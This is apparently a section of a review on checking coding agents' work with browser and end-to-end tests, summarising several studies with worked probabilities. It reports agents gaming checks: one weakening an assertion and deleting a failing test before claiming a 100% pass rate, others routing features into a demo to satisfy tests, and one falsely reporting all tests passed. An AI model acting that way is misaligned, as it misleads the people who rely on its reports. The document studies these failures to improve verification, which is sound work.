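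FeatureLoop suggests that telling an agent about a visible failure often isn't enough for it to fix the program. Agents received reports on 733 stages that failed after the first response, and only 113 (15.4%) of those stages worked completely within two corrections. In 91 of 455 cases, the agent repaired a particular failed requirement, but in 19 of those 91 another stated requirement was still unmet. The reports described only what a user would see, and no model could complete some of the tasks, so the low rate may reflect trouble finding the faults, difficulty repairing them, or both.

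Agents can also check programs that have no screen the way a user would. FeatureLoop tests command-line tools, services and libraries through their public commands and programming interfaces. Willison tells agents to try out web services with curl, a command-line program that sends web requests, and asking them to "explore" often makes them try many different functions. For a library, the agent can write a small program that uses it. However, the agent has to use the same interface as the user. Command-line requests are a good check of a service that other programs call, but when Claude used them to test its copy of claude.ai, it missed faults in the web application.

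The most serious objection concerns tests that the agent is free to rewrite. Lee's system could edit a browser test when it failed, and in one case the test contained this line:

```javascript
expect(value).toBe(5)
```

In its fourth round of repairs, the system changed the line to this:

```javascript
expect(value).toBeTruthy()
```

The new version accepts almost any value except zero or no value, so the program could return the number 4, the number 500 or an error message and still pass. In another set of tests, the system repeatedly failed to repair one case, then deleted it and finally reported a 100% pass rate for the remaining cases.

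Lee documents these as individual incidents and doesn't estimate how often they happen. The study has one author and one prototype, but the incidents show that running a test in a browser doesn't make it harder to weaken. Locking the tests would have prevented both changes, but also legitimate repairs, since the system's job was to update tests that no longer matched the interface. Lee recommends that a person approve any change to what a test expects or to which cases it includes.

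An agent building a new program from a fixed request has less reason to change the tests. Anthropic's 2025 scaffold instructs the agent to edit only the `passes` field in the feature list. The list is in JSON because Claude was less likely to make improper changes to a JSON file than to a Markdown one. A scaffold could enforce the instruction by comparing the feature descriptions with the original list. An evaluator that explores the program without a script has no written expectations that could be weakened, but it may excuse the faults it finds, as Rajasekaran's did.

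### What a second check adds to a pass

In the earlier invented example, 68% of the attempts that passed the tests were correct. Suppose those attempts now go through an end-to-end check that passes 90% of correct code and 30% of wrong code, and that its mistakes are independent of the tests' mistakes. Starting with 2,000 attempts, so that the counts are whole numbers, gives:

| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
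|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Pass the tests | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| Pass both the tests and the end-to-end check | 855 | 135 | 86% |

If *a*₁ and *b*₁ are the rates at which correct and wrong code pass the tests, and *a*₂ and *b*₂ are the same rates for the end-to-end check, then

P(correct given both pass) = *ca*₁*a*₂ / (*ca*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *c*)*b*₁*b*₂).

The check helps because correct code is three times as likely to pass it as wrong code. It rejects 410 attempts that passed the tests, of which 315 are wrong and 95 are correct. An agent that trusts the check might damage the correct ones while looking for a fault that isn't there. If browser timeouts cut the pass rate of correct code to 60% and nothing else changes, the check rejects 380 correct attempts instead of 95, and 81% of the attempts that pass both the tests and the check are correct, down from 86%.

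Independence is the least realistic assumption. The end-to-end check passes 300 of the 1,000 wrong programs, and if its mistakes are independent, 135 of those also pass the tests. But if the same agent misread the request and used that reading in both checks, the overlap will be larger:

| Wrong programs that pass both | All programs that pass both | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 135 (independent mistakes) | 990 | 86% |
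| 220 (some shared blind spots) | 1,075 | 80% |
| 300 (every wrong program that passes the end-to-end check also passes the tests) | 1,155 | 74% |

The end-to-end check passes 30% of all wrong code in each of the three rows, but its value depends on how much it catches of the wrong code that passed the tests. Whoever chooses what to try in the booking form should therefore work from the user's request, preferably before seeing the code or its tests. A separate agent can do this, although it may misread the request in the same way as the builder.

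The calculation also assumes that the end-to-end check runs only after the agent has finished its code. If the agent uses the check's results to revise the code, wrong code may pass the check more than 30% of the time.

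## An experiment that gave agents end-to-end tests while they worked

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz of Microsoft gave two coding agents the same task with and without browser tests they could rerun while revising their code. With the tests, the agents produced far more complete behaviour, but in most of those runs they put some of it in the wrong part of the software.

### A library and its demo

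The task was to rebuild the data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components. Users can sort rows by clicking a column heading, select rows, resize columns and move between cells with the arrow keys. The original has about 5,800 lines of code and is built on React, a framework for web interfaces. The agents had to reproduce its behaviour in Angular, a different framework.

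The researchers asked for a library, which is code that other programmers can add to their applications. A shop could use the table to list orders, and a hospital could use it to list appointments, without either writing its own sorting code. The task description required reusable building blocks and ruled out "monolithic demos".

The library's table appears in a browser only when an application puts it on a page and fills it with rows, so library developers usually write a demo application with a page for each typical use. The researchers' 222 browser tests also needed such pages. The tests opened them by fixed names and worked with any demo that had pages with those names. One test clicks the same column heading three times and checks that the rows are back in ascending order. It passes whether the sorting code is in the library or in the demo.

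Both agents ran in GitHub Copilot CLI, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. Each agent did the task three times under each of three conditions. In the first, it had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them at any time, and its instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, it had the same access but the instructions left out that warning. Agents with access could see each test's name and result but not its code. The original table passes all 222 tests, so a faithful copy could too.

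| Agent | Browser tests | Tests passed in each run | Runs where the demo replaced part of the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Not available | 177, 165, 189 | – |
| Claude | Available, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude | Available, no warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT | Not available | 148, 166, 173 | – |
| GPT | Available, with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT | Available, no warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

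### What the agents missed without the tests

The six runs without the tests produced real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. The agents checked their work with unit tests they wrote themselves, and none ran a browser test. In the run that scored 189, Claude considered an end-to-end test in a browser but decided against it because the page rendered correctly and the unit tests covered the logic. According to the researchers, the 33 behaviours it missed were interactive ones that unit tests don't cover.

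This is a clear case of early stopping. The agents had instructions to verify their work against the original and to exit once they believed it was complete and correct, and every run ended because the agent chose to end it. Claude worked for 17 to 27 minutes without the browser tests and for 65 to 221 minutes with them, running them 35 to 114 times. The tests both revealed faults and kept Claude working longer, so the experiment can't show how much the extra time would have achieved without the feedback.

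To score these six libraries, the researchers had to write a demo for each, with about 28 pages modelled on the original library's examples. One demo included navigation behaviour that its library lacked, and removing it lowered that GPT run's score from 170 to 148. The researchers estimated that the remaining errors affected one to eight behaviours per run, too few to account for the gaps.

### Where the behaviour went

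In eleven of the twelve runs with access to the tests, the agent used them and its library scored 221 or 222. In the twelfth, GPT displayed the test program's help text once but never ran the tests. It finished after about nine minutes with a library that scored 161, much like the runs without access.

The researchers then audited the code from these twelve runs. They looked at the four table features with state that changes during use: selection, sorting, column widths and keyboard navigation. For each feature, they checked whether the library had code that stored and updated this state, and whether the demo called that code. Importing only a type definition didn't count as a call.

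In 28 of the 48 cases, the demo used the library. In 12, the library had the necessary code, but the demo used its own version. In the other 8, the behaviour existed only in the demo. These 20 failures occurred in two of Claude's six runs and five of GPT's six.

The worst was a GPT run that put everything into one file of 1,758 lines and delivered no library. In its closing message, GPT listed sorting, selection and resizing as implemented and said that all 222 tests had passed, but the researchers counted 221 passes when they scored it. In another run, GPT wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library had no code for sorting, selection or resizing. A programmer who wanted any of these features would have to copy the code from the demo.

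This failure differs from the one in SpecBench, where hidden tests exposed features that didn't work together. Here the table behaved correctly on the screen, but the code wasn't organised as required, so more browser tests of the same demo, even hidden ones, would probably have passed too.

Keyboard navigation stayed in the library in ten of the eleven runs that used the tests. The researchers suggest this may be because of how the original provides each feature. Navigation is a ready-made handler that a page attaches to the table, while selection and sorting are objects that hold data and that the page has to call. An agent writing a page may find it easier to keep that data on the page itself.

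Some of Claude's runs also lost quality in ways the audit didn't count. All three libraries it built without browser tests included the file needed to publish an Angular package and 10 or 11 files of unit tests. None of its six runs with browser tests included either, even when the demo used the library throughout. Leaving out the unit tests may have been reasonable, since the agent had better tests to run, but without the package file the library is harder for anyone else to install.

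### Disabling the library

Reading code can mislead an auditor, so the researchers checked their verdicts by experiment. They replaced a library function with one that does nothing and reran the tests for that part of the table. Column resizing shows the difference between the two kinds of demo, here in simplified code:

```ts
// Claude's demo calls the library
sizing.setColumnWidth(column, newWidth);

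// GPT's demo has its own version
widths[column] = Math.max(minimum, widths[column] + change);
```

Both runs had passed all 29 resize tests. After the researchers disabled the library's function, 12 of the 29 failed in Claude's run, while GPT's run still passed all 29. They then disabled each of the 12 unused parts in the same way, and no test result changed. For comparison, they disabled keyboard navigation in two runs where the demo did use the library, and passing tests fell from 34 to 19 in one and from 34 to 27 in the other.

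This is strong evidence that the demos didn't depend on those parts of the library, but some of the unused code might still work if an application called it. The researchers could have checked by attaching their own demos, as they had for the runs without tests. They did this for only one of the twelve runs, the one where GPT never ran the tests, so nobody knows how the six libraries delivered in the affected runs would score.

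It also makes the main comparison less direct, because the scores of 148 to 189 are for libraries, while a score of 222 can be for a demo. The four Claude runs in which the demo used the library for all four parts give a fairer comparison. They all scored 222, compared with 165 to 189 for Claude without the tests. In those runs, the end-to-end tests very probably improved the library itself.

### The warning, and other differences between the prompts

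The demo replaced part of the library in two of the six runs with the warning and in five of the six without it. Claude did this twice, both times without the warning. GPT did it in every run where it used the tests, regardless of its instructions. With so few runs, the difference could be luck. If the warning had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would occur about 12% of the time.

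The two prompts differ in more than the warning. The prompt without the warning also omits advice to keep the table's data in services, which are Angular objects that several parts of a program can share. It tells the agent to look at the name of each failed test and fix the corresponding component. It also tells the agent to finish only when the tests pass and the task's requirements are covered. Any of these differences could have drawn the agent's attention away from the library, and the researchers don't claim to have isolated the warning's effect.

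The paper claims that no agent used the tests only as a development aid. Apart from the missing package files, Claude's three runs with the warning look like counterexamples, because in each run the library passed every test and the demo used it throughout.

The comparison with the runs that had no tests is similarly complicated, because agents with access to the tests also received the original's example pages and had to build a demo before they could run any test. An agent that builds no demo can put the sorting code only in the library, so it is unsurprising that the researchers found no displaced behaviour in the six runs without tests. They even classed keyboard navigation as sound in a Claude run whose library had no code for moving between cells with the arrow keys, because the researchers' own demo supplied what the tests needed.

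The study covered one task and two agents, with three runs per condition, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often, as the researchers acknowledge. They also argue that agents aren't disposed to try their work as a user would unless told to. That claim is too broad, because in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran its finished demo unprompted in 80% of trials, and GPT-5 did so in 53%.

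### Using the library from a program the agent did not write

The agents in the experiment wrote both the library and the only program that used it. If someone else writes that program and the agent can't change it, the library has to provide the sorting. For the runs without tests, the researchers wrote such programs by hand as demos. These took between 1,240 and 3,392 lines of code per library, partly because each agent had organised its library differently. An independent program can also hide a gap by accidentally supplying the missing behaviour itself, as happened with the score that was corrected to 148.

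Agreeing on function and command names beforehand avoids writing a new program for every library. In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give each agent a list of the functions and commands its software must offer, but leave the internal design to the agent. When the agent submits its work, they copy it into a fresh environment without internet access and run hidden tests that call those functions. Software that relies on something the agent installed elsewhere on its machine fails in the new environment. Before releasing a task, they confirm that the tests reject versions with planted faults or forbidden shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra passed every hidden test on 15 of the 17 tasks, so a current agent can often deliver software that works outside its workspace. The benchmark doesn't compare these results with runs where the agent could see the tests.

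Another option is to have other agents write programs that use the library. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 15 kinds of library and 242 programming problems. The tests of these programs barely distinguished good libraries from bad ones, because the agents wrote whatever they needed themselves. On average the programs passed between 84.1% and 86.6% of their tests, depending on which model had written the library, and 86.4% with no library. In one sample of 180 programs, 41% of the lines that agents had rebuilt duplicated functions that were already in the library but were hidden or broken.

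An independent agent can therefore cover for a hollow library just as the demos did in the Microsoft experiment. To catch this, Orlanski and colleagues also measured how much code each program needed. If *q* is the share of tests a program passes and *s* is its simplicity, then

score = *q*² × *s*.

Simplicity compares the program's size and complexity with those of an expert's solution, and it equals 1 when the program is no larger or more complex than the expert's. A program that passes every test but is one and a half times as large scores 0.67. On a scale of 0 to 100, programs written with Claude Opus 5.5's libraries averaged 48.9, compared with 34.4 for programs written without a library. Programs written with DeepSeek V4 Pro's libraries averaged 31.2, lower than those written without a library, even though they passed 84.9% of their tests.

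In the same study, GPT-6 Astra was instructed to test its libraries on other agents before finishing. Its score rose from 44.1 to 46.4, while the cost of producing a library nearly doubled. Astra was also instructed to sketch example programs first and include them with the library, so the gain can't be credited to the testing alone.

Existing software provides a better independent test, because nobody wrote it to suit the new code. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code write new versions of ten Linux programs from their documentation. One was `make`, which programmers use to build software from source code. The new `make` passed all the tests the agents had written and went through more than 20 audits by a separate agent, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers then tried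 building the Linux kernel and 17 other packages with it, including PostgreSQL and SQLite. This exposed many missing features, which took about another week to implement and debug. The approach suits replacements for established tools, but a program with a new interface has no existing software that uses it.

Independent checks may find little when the agent is strong and the request is precise. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) planted faults in agent-built services and compared the agent's own tests with independent ones. The independent tests did better on 11 faults, the agent's own tests did better on 1, and the two did equally well on 34. But the agent's finished programs had no faults before the researchers planted some, and each independent check used 67,000 to 126,000 tokens.

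In *The Check Becomes the Spec*, Crosley draws on the Microsoft experiment to advise people who run coding agents. He recommends withholding some acceptance checks from the agent, confirming that every check can fail, and importing the finished library from its package as an outside user would. He reports no measurements, but importing the package would have immediately exposed the run that delivered no library.

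The disabling test also helps someone who has only the agent's own demo. They can remove the body of one library function at a time and rerun the tests. If every test still passes, either the demo doesn't use that function or no test covers it, so the original pass was no evidence that the function works.
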